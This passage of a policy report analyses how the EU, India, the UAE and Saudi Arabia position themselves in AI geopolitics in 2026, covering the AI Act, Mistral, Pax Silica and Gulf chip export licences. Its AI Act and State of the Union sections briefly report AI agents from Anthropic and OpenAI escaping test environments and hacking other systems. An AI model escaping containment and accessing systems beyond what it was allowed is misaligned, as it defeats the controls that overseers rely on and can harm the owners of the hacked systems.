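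France's purchases have not always matched its objections. In April 2026 it announced that all government computers would switch from Windows to the open-source system Linux. But RUSI notes that France's domestic intelligence agency had extended its partnership with Palantir in December 2025, and France promised to replace the company only after the Anthropic episode.

The State Department's Helberg presented Pax Silica as an alternative to digital sovereignty, which he argued leads countries to spend money duplicating what others already have. He told the Financial Times that Pax Silica would promote "innovation sovereignty", according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). He named the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, as his target, but his argument applies equally to the package Brussels had published three weeks earlier.

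Helberg is right that duplication is expensive, but a government worried about being cut off spends the money in order to have a duplicate. The European Commission avoided the disagreement by claiming both positions, announcing that the signature would contribute to Europe's technological sovereignty.

Critics also objected to how the EU joined. *Binding Without Debating* (2026), on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog, complains that the European Parliament held no debate beforehand and that nobody published an impact assessment. The complaint is fair, since governments had argued over the decision in private for weeks, but the declaration binds the EU much less than the title suggests.

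### From independence to value

The Commission president's annual State of the Union speech, which sets out her plans to the European Parliament, changed more between 2025 and 2026 than the policies did. Von der Leyen (2025) said in *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* that "a European AI is essential for our future independence" and promised massive investment in AI gigafactories, very large computing centres where European start-ups could train their next models.

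A year later, on 16 September 2026, she told Parliament that "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to gain the most from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift. Von der Leyen saw Europe's opportunity in using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles. The European Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), promised initiatives in November for sectors where Europe has good industrial data.

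The rest of the Commission's language did not change to match. At the start of the same speech, *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) said that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans". A longer progress report published for the occasion, *State of the Union 2026*, still listed AI among the industries in which Europe can lead.

The new position is easier to defend on economic grounds than on security grounds. It makes sense if frontier models are only slightly more valuable than others. If they are much more valuable, Europe's gains depend on continued access to models that others build, and Washington had interrupted that access three months before the speech. Nicole Lemke of the policy institute interface told Soares and Jahangir that Europe does not need to win the race to build ever larger models, but does need enough technical depth in models and hardware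 to keep its advantage in applying them.

Von der Leyen also wanted to help "pace the frontier" by bringing the main frontier labs together for talks. She noted that AI agents had escaped their test environments and that the heads of leading companies had warned that work on self-improving models should slow down. Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, complained that von der Leyen had copied the rhetoric of Anthropic's chief executive almost wholesale. Europe has less to lose from a slowdown than the US because it has no leading lab to hold back and would gain time to catch up. This gives American officials a reason to doubt Europe's motives, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

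### Mistral and the gigafactories

Europe's best claim to be a third centre of AI is Mistral AI, its best-known model developer. Mistral was founded in Paris in 2023 and publishes the weights of many of its models. In September 2025 ASML, Europe's most important chip company, invested €1.3 billion in a funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, and became its largest shareholder. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, about half as many as Japan plans for Noetra.

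Mistral gives a European ministry a supplier under European law whose open models it can keep. In the earlier illustration, that raises the value of the best alternative from 70 to perhaps 75 or 80, which lowers what an American supplier can demand. A third centre would have to come closer to 100. Only one of the almost 100 notable models that Epoch AI counted over about a year came from the EU, according to *How Europe is fighting for digital sovereignty*, an article written shortly before the Commission published its package. The article contrasts a new €1 billion data centre near Munich, which German politicians celebrated, with the more than 350 times as much that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested in 2025 alone.

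The gigafactories are meant to narrow that gap. In 2025 the Commission proposed raising €20 billion for up to five of them, each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, and expected private investors to pay for most of it. By June 2025 it had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest from 16 member states. Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 200,000 AI chips at one site in Memphis in 2025, before any gigafactory existed, about twice as many as planned for each gigafactory.

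Half a million chips across five sites would still be a large addition to Europe's computing power, and enough to train a serious model if one lab could use most of them at once. But the Commission wants to share them among start-ups and industry, which spreads the benefit and makes a European frontier model less likely. The chips will also be mostly American, and the trade agreement's $40 billion of purchases is intended for European computing centres, so Washington could delay an expansion.

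In September 2026 von der Leyen told Parliament that the EU had already done a lot on gigafactories. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the EU was taking digital sovereignty more seriously than ever but had not effectively reduced its dependence. Verdi is right, judging by the computing power and models Europe has today, and the world's AI remains bipolar.

Some Europeans still want to build frontier AI. The French presidency announced the launch of EFAI, a public-private initiative for research on sovereign European AI, on 2 December 2026, the same day as the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). EFAI's importance will depend on whether the partners give one team enough computing power to compete or divide the money among many countries and institutes, as European research programmes usually do.

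### The AI Act and access to the European market

The EU can influence AI developers without having a frontier lab, because companies want to sell to its 450 million people and it sets the terms for doing so. Under its AI Act of 2024, a developer must follow European rules for any general-purpose model it puts on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

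These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order changes to it, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission may soon use these powers against the two most prominent American labs. Bloomberg, relayed by Reuters, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Euronews had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models.

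Some lawyers think the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission can answer that the duty to assess and reduce risks covers a model's whole life, including development. Its case would be stronger if the escaped agents ran on a model already on the European market than if the model had never been released.

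If the Commission found a violation, it could impose a fine much more easily than a ban. Banning Claude or ChatGPT in Europe would do to European customers what Washington did in June, and European firms would be the first to complain. A company can also threaten to release new models late in Europe, or not at all. The Commission's threat to exclude a company would be more credible if Europe had a good replacement, so how firmly it can enforce its rules depends partly on Mistral's progress.

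American pressure weakens enforcement too. The Trump administration objects to EU technology rules that it considers unfair to American companies, and RUSI notes that the administration has used American technology as leverage in other disputes. The EU has meanwhile loosened the AI Act through the AI Omnibus amendments. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen was praising guardrails while her Commission worked with the tech industry to deregulate.

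Even so, the Act gives the Commission a legal right to examine an American lab's models, while most middle powers have to ask for access. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models largely because the companies agree to it. But the Commission's right depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept its strongest model for its own staff, it could argue that the model was still in development and that the Commission had no right to examine it.

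## India: strategic autonomy within a US-led pact

European officials speak of sovereignty for Europe, whereas India's leaders say they want a multipolar world. Their own policy is strategic autonomy, under which India seeks the ability to decide and act without another state's consent. The policy grew out of India's refusal to join either side in the Cold War. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) observes that other countries increasingly want to copy it. In 2026 India nevertheless signed three American-led texts on AI and its supply chains and stayed out of China's WAICO.

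### What Modi and Jaishankar mean by multipolar

On 6 March 2026 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign-policy conference in New Delhi, that a handful of powers could no longer settle world affairs between themselves. He was predicting multipolarity as well as wishing for it when he said it was "here to stay" (The Statesman, *‘Multipolarity is here to stay’*, 2026). According to the news agency ANI, he argued that no country leads in enough fields to be an overall hegemon, and that different parts of the world will be strong in different fields.

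This argument is compatible with American AI hegemony. One country could own most of the world's computing power while others held the oil, the rare earths or the factories, and the world would still be multipolar in Jaishankar's sense. India would then get its AI by bargaining with its strengths in other areas.

On 25 June, while the US order against Fable and Mythos was still in force, External Affairs Minister S Jaishankar told a forum in South Korea that a fragmented world was in some ways good, because it meant "less dominance, more space and greater democratization" (*Keynote address by EAM Dr. S Jaishankar at the Jeju Forum*, 2026). In August he advised countries and companies to "distrust and diversify", and added that India would go on doing business with everyone, including China, according to the foreign-affairs magazine India's World. He has also said that for a society like India's,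 responsible AI means developing indigenous tools, as reported in Outlook Business' *Global South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape*.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, the first of the global AI summits held in a developing country, that AI "must not be a monopoly" and that data belongs to those who generate it, according to the official text (PMINDIA, 2026). He said some countries and companies treat AI as a "strategic asset" to develop in secret, but India believes AI helps the world only when developers share it, with open code that young programmers everywhere can improve.

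India gives up little by arguing for openness, since it has no frontier model to keep secret. But the argument clashed with what Washington wanted from the same summit. *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World, reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said at the summit that the United States wanted the world to use the American AI stack, including its chips. The day after Modi's speech, India signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

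### Why India signed

Six months earlier the two governments had been in a trade war. The United States charged a 25% tariff on Indian goods and added another 25% because India was buying discounted Russian oil, purchases New Delhi defended as a way to hold down inflation. In early February 2026 Trump cut the first tariff to 18% and dropped the second after, by the American account, Modi agreed to stop buying the oil. *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) presents the signature as part of this reset. Under the interim trade framework, the two countries also expected to trade more graphics processors and other data-centre equipment.

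Hours after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used did not allow him to impose such tariffs. India had therefore bargained for relief from tariffs that turned out to be unlawful, although Trump quickly imposed a new one under another law. The thaw was partial, and in September Chatham House still described relations with the Trump administration as strained and the trade talks as unfinished.

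India had industrial reasons too. It has a large share of the world's chip-design engineers, many of whom work for American companies, but it makes few chips. The American company Micron has built a plant in Gujarat to assemble and test memory chips, and the Tata group is building a factory for older types of chips with a Taiwanese partner. India also holds some of the largest reserves of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, but mines less than 1% of world output. When China restricted exports of these magnets in 2025, Indian carmakers ran short. A partnership that promises joint investment outside China therefore suits India. Earlier in February, Jaishankar had attended an American meeting on critical minerals.

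The best-known line from the ceremony, "We say no to weaponised dependency, and we say no to blackmail," came from the State Department's Helberg, who again had China in mind. NewKerala's headline, *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration, Rejects "Weaponised Dependency"*, credits India with the rejection instead.

The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, offered India a more flattering reason. In Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026), he praises its determination "to chart your own course". In the same speech, he asks whether innovation will happen in Bangalore and Silicon Valley or in "surveillance states", although strategic autonomy had traditionally meant declining to choose sides in this way.

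### The argument in India

The most prominent early criticism was that India had not joined sooner. When the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 without India, the opposition Congress party blamed the decline in Modi's relations with Trump. After India signed, Organiser, a weekly close to the Hindu-nationalist movement that backs Modi's party, called the country's entry a game changer in *Pax Silica* (2026).

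The sceptics worry about dependence on any foreign supplier. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, told India's World that relying more on foreign technology, "whether American or Chinese", is a concern because the supplier can shut off access overnight. The June order, issued within four months of the signing, showed that this can happen with American technology.

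Defenders of India's decision to sign can reply that it would have lost Fable anyway, since the order treated members and non-members alike. They can add that the declaration is not binding, so India gained a place in talks on chips and minerals without giving up any legal freedom. These arguments support signing well, but they are a poor defence of the pact itself, because a non-binding declaration also cannot protect India from such orders.

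Later in June, India joined the statement in favour of light AI regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). In November it also signed the San Francisco Declaration, as Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported.

### Subsidised chips and the Sarvam models

India's domestic effort is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion (then about $1.25 billion). The mission relies on private data-centre companies rather than a national supercomputer. The companies rent processors to approved start-ups, universities and public bodies, and the mission pays up to 40% of the bill. By early 2026 the scheme offered more than 38,000 processors at an average of about ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour, well under half of what the big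 American clouds usually charge for an Nvidia H100.

That is more chips than Japan plans for Noetra and almost three times as many as Mistral has bought for its site near Paris. But they are spread across many data centres and users, so no single team can train on all of them. Nearly all are foreign designs, mostly Nvidia's, so a lower hourly rate does not reduce India's exposure to American export rules.

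In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up, to build the first model under the mission, and gave it access to 4,096 H100s. Running them continuously for six months costs a user about ₹1.2 billion at the average subsidised price, so the mission can easily afford to support a serious mid-sized model.

Sarvam's first attempt at a bigger model was Sarvam-M, an adapted version of a model from the French company Mistral, released in May 2025. The investor Deedy Das mocked it for getting 23 downloads in two days. At the February 2026 summit, Sarvam unveiled two models that it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and it later published the weights of both. Modi told the summit that three Indian companies had launched models or apps there.

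In Sarvam's results, its larger model performs about as well as open models of similar size, such as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That is respectable for a small company, but the strongest Chinese open-weight models are far ahead of both. Sarvam has an advantage in Indian languages, and in speech for people who would rather talk than type. Its best-known public customer, the authority that runs the national identity system Aadhaar, agreed in 2025 to use Sarvam's voice tools on its own servers, cut off from the internet, so no foreign government can switch the service off.

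In terms of the earlier illustration, Sarvam gives India an alternative worth perhaps 30 or 40 for writing software and much more for answering a villager's question in Odia. Answering such questions matters to many more Indians, but writing software matters more for bargaining with Washington or defending a power grid.

Spending has lagged behind the plans. India's World reports that the government set aside ₹20 billion for AI in the financial year to March 2026 and spent ₹3.79 billion, about 19%. The unspent money would have covered the full cost of several training runs on the scale of Sarvam's. The next budget halved the allocation to ₹10 billion. Slow tenders may explain some of the underspending, but a government determined to build a third centre of AI would have found ways to spend the money.

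### American data centres, untaxed until 2047

American companies have promised to spend far more in India than the Indian government is spending on AI. Google has promised $15 billion over five years for an AI hub at Visakhapatnam on the east coast, with the Indian groups Adani and Airtel as partners. This is about twelve times the budget of the government's IndiaAI Mission. Microsoft has promised $17.5 billion by 2029, and Amazon $35 billion by 2030, though Amazon's figure also covers its shopping and delivery businesses.

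Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman's budget of 1 February 2026 added a tax incentive for foreign cloud companies to use data centres in India. Previously, a foreign company that served customers around the world from Indian servers risked Indian tax officials claiming a share of that worldwide income. The budget exempts this income until 2047, provided the company sells to customers in India through an Indian reseller, which pays tax in the normal way. If the data centre operator belongs to the same group as the cloud company, the tax office will accept a taxable profit of 15% of the operator's costs.

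None of these conditions obliges Google or Microsoft to keep giving Indian customers access to their best models, or to reserve chips for Indian laboratories. Forethought proposed that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access, but India has given the companies a reason to build there without asking for that guarantee.

The buildings do give New Delhi some leverage. A company with billions of dollars of equipment in Andhra Pradesh has a strong interest in good relations with India and would lobby Washington against another cut-off. But, as in June, it may have little time to do so before an order takes effect.

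### WAICO, BRICS and Chinese models

India kept its distance from WAICO almost from the start. In August 2025 it was preparing for a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security group led by China and Russia. Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body* reported that Indian officials were ready to endorse friendly language about AI cooperation, including a mention of WAICO, but not to join it. At the summit, India and the other members promised closer cooperation on AI, according to Republic World's *India Pledges Commitment to AI Collaboration At SCO Summit* (2025).

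Distrust of Beijing explains India's refusal to join WAICO, a Chinese organisation, better than deference to the United States does. American tariffs on India reached 50% that same month, so New Delhi had reason to annoy Washington, but it still would not join. Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought on their Himalayan border in 2020, and Pakistan would later be among WAICO's founders.

When WAICO's founders signed in Shanghai in July 2026, India sent a delegation led by a mid-ranking official to the accompanying conference. India's World notes that India was the only founding BRICS member to stay out. Manoj P V of the Indian think tank CPPR criticised the decision in The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), warning that India could isolate itself while others wrote the rules. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that membership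 had grown to 38 by August and that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. India, unlike Kazakhstan, had no WAICO membership to give up.

India chaired BRICS in 2026 and used the position to promote its own AI summit without attacking China's. In May the foreign ministers could not agree on a joint statement because of the war in Iran, so India issued the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). It congratulates India on the AI Impact Summit and acknowledges Shanghai's annual AI conference, but does not mention WAICO. It also commits the members to carry out their 2025 statement on AI governance, which favours open-source development and a leading role for the UN (Cardoso, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*, 2025).

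In the September *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (El Ciudadano, 2026), the leaders commit to "strengthening multilateralism and multipolarity". China and Russia also signed the declaration, and Beijing can read this phrase as an end to American dominance while New Delhi reads it as a seat for India. Chatham House describes India's aim as a BRICS that is non-Western without being anti-Western.

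Indian companies are less cautious about China than their government is. Executives cited by India's World say that Chinese open-weight models can cut the cost of running a service to about a tenth, and some start-ups build products on an American model, then move them to a Chinese one. The government has mainly restricted its own staff and Chinese apps. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, and in early 2025 the finance ministry told employees to keep ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, off office devices. At about the same time, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers. Treating Chinese apps differently from Chinese models hosted in India is sensible, because a model on an Indian server sends no data to China.

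### A hedge in diplomacy and a lean in AI

India hedges in its diplomacy as a whole, though it strikes a different balance in AI. In 2026 Modi signed an SCO declaration condemning American and Israeli attacks on Iran, while India was also a partner in Pax Silica.

| If India mainly wanted | It would | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| A third centre of AI | Give one team enough chips for a near-frontier model, alone or with other countries | Spent a fifth of one year's AI budget and backed mid-sized models |
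| To keep both superpowers bidding | Take part officially in both sides' AI projects | Joined Pax Silica, stayed out of WAICO and let companies use Chinese models |
| American leadership | Accept American limits on Chinese technology | Signed three American-led texts without banning Chinese open models |

The evidence is consistent with India leaning towards the United States while hedging through low-cost private use of Chinese models and small-scale public support for Sarvam. It doesn't fit a serious attempt to make AI itself multipolar. The lean may owe more to India's quarrel with China than to any liking for American leadership, and that quarrel is easing. Chatham House reports progress on the border dispute in August.

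China takes over as BRICS chair in 2027 (朱 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*), and Beijing plans to extend WAICO's work through the group. This will test whether India is hedging or leaning towards the US. If India joined a BRICS centre for AI once relations with China had improved, its earlier refusal would seem to have been about the border dispute, and hedging would be the better description. If it still refused, its lean towards the US would look more settled.

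An American request to remove Chinese open-weight models from Indian banks or ministries would be a harder test of India's autonomy, because complying would cost Indian companies money and take away their main alternative to American suppliers. If India were seriously trying to become a third centre of AI power, the first signs would be a fully spent IndiaAI budget and a single large cluster reserved for one laboratory.

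## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: American chips and Chinese ties

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have asked for chips in return for offering American companies money, energy and sites for data centres, whereas India exempted foreign cloud companies from tax until 2047 without asking for chips or models. The US government also expects the two Gulf states to limit their ties with China. The UAE has done more to limit those ties and has received more in return.

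### What the Gulf has to sell

American AI companies are struggling to find places to build data centres at home. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how slow permits and crowded power grids push computing abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area.

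The Gulf states can build quickly. Before the 2026 war with Iran, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the usual two years in the United States, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Electricity is also cheap. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks puts the Saudi tariff for cloud computing at 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, about half the average American industrial price.

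Their ambitions vary. The chief executive of G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, wants the UAE to export intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). According to i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026), the country wants to build the infrastructure for AI and is not trying to match the best American models or chips. A Saudi-based executive quoted by Just Security hoped that the Gulf would become the "third epicenter" of AI after the United States and China. That would be a multipolar order, and it would require enough chips to train frontier models.

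### G42 gives up Chinese equipment

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the company. Beacon Global Strategies' *Building Data Centers in the Middle East* notes that the agreement committed G42 to removing all Chinese equipment from its operations.

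G42 thereby gave up its threat to buy from China, then waited 19 months for an American licence to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The threat was probably weak, since Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Just Security reports that even after the promise, members of Congress kept repeating intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China.

### From 500,000 chips to 35,000

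In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. The two governments also agreed on a cooperation framework, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

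The best-known number from that week comes from two unnamed sources, who told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025), that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and American companies would get a large part of the rest. The annual total was about ten times the UAE's entire quota under Biden's diffusion rule. A Bloomberg report on the talks, carried by Fortune (2025), mentioned worries that the hardware would end up in China.

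The first data centre on the campus is Stargate UAE. Under the plan on the Emirati president's website, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. IEEE ComSoc reports that G42 pays for the buildings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the UAE will also invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. When they announced the project, the partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026 and had not finalised the rest.

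The Middle East Institute in Washington estimates that a gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, the full Stargate UAE would use up one year's imports under the reported agreement.

The chips came slowly because rules from October 2023 still required a licence for each sale. The Commerce Department approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE after the Emiratis committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States, according to TechInformed. On 19 November 2025, the department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell GB300s each. That many chips would need about 70 megawatts of power by the Middle East Institute's ratio, or 100 by Just Security's estimate.

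Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that both licences depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the requirements, and the Middle East Institute urged it to, because other buyers could not tell what they would have to meet. By July 2026 G42 had received only a first batch of chips, of undisclosed size, according to Just Security.

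### How the July 2026 rule works

On 10 July 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, changed the UAE's status in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register.

American export rules sort countries into lettered groups. The UAE had been in D:3 and D:4, which cover countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or missiles. BIS requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to countries in D:4. The new rule took the UAE out of both groups and put it in A:5, alongside many of America's closest allies.

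The UAE's move from D:4 to A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept it except where the company receiving the chips and every end user are on an approved list. Only buyers on the list can use Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that lets them import certain military, space and nuclear-power goods without individual licences.

| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Strategic Trade Authorization |
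|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence | No |

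A company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. This gives the State Department a formal say, which it lacked in the June order against Anthropic.

The approval for G42 and Core42 has an unusual condition that they must apply to stay on the list if they have not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that BIS does not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security. The UAE would then be selling most of its national AI champion to Americans to keep it supplied with chips.

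Just Security describes the UAE's new access as "near-unfettered", which fits G42 and the government. But Morgan Lewis writes that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the country, which fits the situation of a private Emirati bank that wants to buy its own Nvidia cluster.

### The official reasons and the criticism

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's long cooperation against Iran and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It also praised Emirati export controls and pointed to more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) describes the $1 trillion only as a pledge. Semafor also reports that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has this status.

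Just Security doubts that the United States got much in return. The UAE made no visible new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. The article also warns that Chinese companies may find it easier to rent time on chips in the UAE, because G42 no longer needs the US licences whose conditions limited remote access. The requirement that BIS approve every end user may not close that gap, since older BIS opinions do not treat remote use of cloud software as an export.

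The article's sharpest criticism concerns the half a billion dollars that Sheikh Tahnoon paid, before the November 2025 licences, for a share of a cryptocurrency company started by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Just Security suggests that this tie may have helped the UAE but does not show that it led to the licences or the rule. An administration at war with Iran had other reasons to reward a supporter. A later administration could still cite the stake as a reason to undo the arrangement.

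Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company is on the list, so he has an obvious interest in the rule.

### Humain, the "Switzerland" of open models

Saudi Arabia set up Humain in May 2025, shortly before Trump's visit, under the Public Investment Fund, its sovereign wealth fund. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, used to run the technology arm of the oil company Aramco. Most of Humain's partners are American:

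- Nvidia and Amazon, to put 150,000 chips in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh, according to Fortune (2025)
- xAI, to use a 500-megawatt data centre with Nvidia chips
- Google, in a $10 billion partnership listed by Latitude Media
- Cisco and the chip designer AMD, as investors in a cloud project that Kruppa, in *Saudi Arabia, Looking Homeward in AI Buildout, Taps Cisco and AMD*, describes

Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI. In October 2025 Amin said he had guaranteed American officials that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The licence for 35,000 chips came three weeks later.

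Saudi Arabia has not had a rule like the Emirati one, so Humain still needs licences. On the day it got its first licence, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that in October 2026 Humain announced a programme with Nvidia for around 27,000 chips, less than 5% of that number.

Amin's plan for models is more independent than his plan for chips. He told Martin (2026), in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, that building a frontier model takes researchers and computing power that Humain doesn't have. Humain had trained its own Arabic model, Allam, on about 4,000 processors, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. He wants Humain to be a marketplace instead, "a Switzerland for open models". Asked about the American cut-off in June, he said open weights would protect Saudi Arabia in any geopolitical scenario.

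The marketplace has suppliers from several countries. America's Reflection AI is helping Humain improve Allam. France's Mistral has agreed to develop Arabic, cybersecurity and voice models with Humain in a partnership worth hundreds of millions of euros. In September 2026 Humain released humain-m3, an Arabic model based on MiniMax-M3, an open model from the Shanghai company MiniMax.

Humain-m3 has 428 billion parameters, and its developers trained it further on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic text. Dou reports in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* that it averaged 89.37% on seven Arabic benchmarks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are Humain's own results, and Arabic benchmarks show little about how well the model writes code or defends a network. Dou also calls it the first large language model designed specifically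 for Arabic, but Allam came earlier.

Humain commissioned the model and MiniMax delivered it, according to the announcement carried by GDN Online, so Saudi Arabia did more than download free Chinese weights. A Chinese company therefore did work that could have taught Saudi engineers how to train a large model if they had done it themselves. But Humain offers the model on its own platform, and if Humain holds the weights, neither Beijing nor MiniMax can withdraw them.

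Whether the deal broke a promise to Washington depends on how broad the promise was. Amin's public guarantee covered Huawei equipment, which does not include AI models. But Marks writes that Humain said it would not build on any Chinese technology, and humain-m3 is hard to reconcile with that promise. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) interprets the deal as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partnerships.

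Humain doesn't seem to have lost its American suppliers over the choice, since Nvidia announced the 27,000-chip programme with it a month later. Saudi Arabia has used Chinese companies only in the layer where Washington can't cut it off.

The UAE hedges more cautiously than Saudi Arabia, with American and French partners. G42 joined an alliance for open models started by Nvidia, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called frontier open models "essential" (Combs 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). MGX has put more money into the Paris data-centre project built around Mistral. Unlike Saudi Arabia, the UAE also signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. The UAE's special export status gives it more to lose from a public deal with a Chinese lab.

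Humain's more pressing problem may be money. Amin puts the cost of a data centre at $11–12 million per megawatt, so the 3 gigawatts he has announced would cost $33–36 billion. He wants shareholders to provide 30% and outside investors the rest. The American investment firm Blackstone has committed $3 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Humain is turning to outside investors as the kingdom reins in its spending. Humain plans to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029.

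### Data centres in a war zone

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes also cut power to the buildings and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the site in Bahrain for supporting American military and intelligence operations.

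Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles hit its Bahrain data centres again after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also threatened Stargate UAE in a video. Gulf governments had hoped that American data centres would give Washington a stake in defending their countries, but the data centres became targets for Iran.

The war has also weakened the financial case for building data centres in the UAE. A Just Security analysis finds that a data centre there is likely to earn less than one in the United States. It assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the investment each year, and it describes these assumptions as conservative. Skilled workers may also leave the UAE, where only about 15% of AI specialists were educated domestically,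 compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia.

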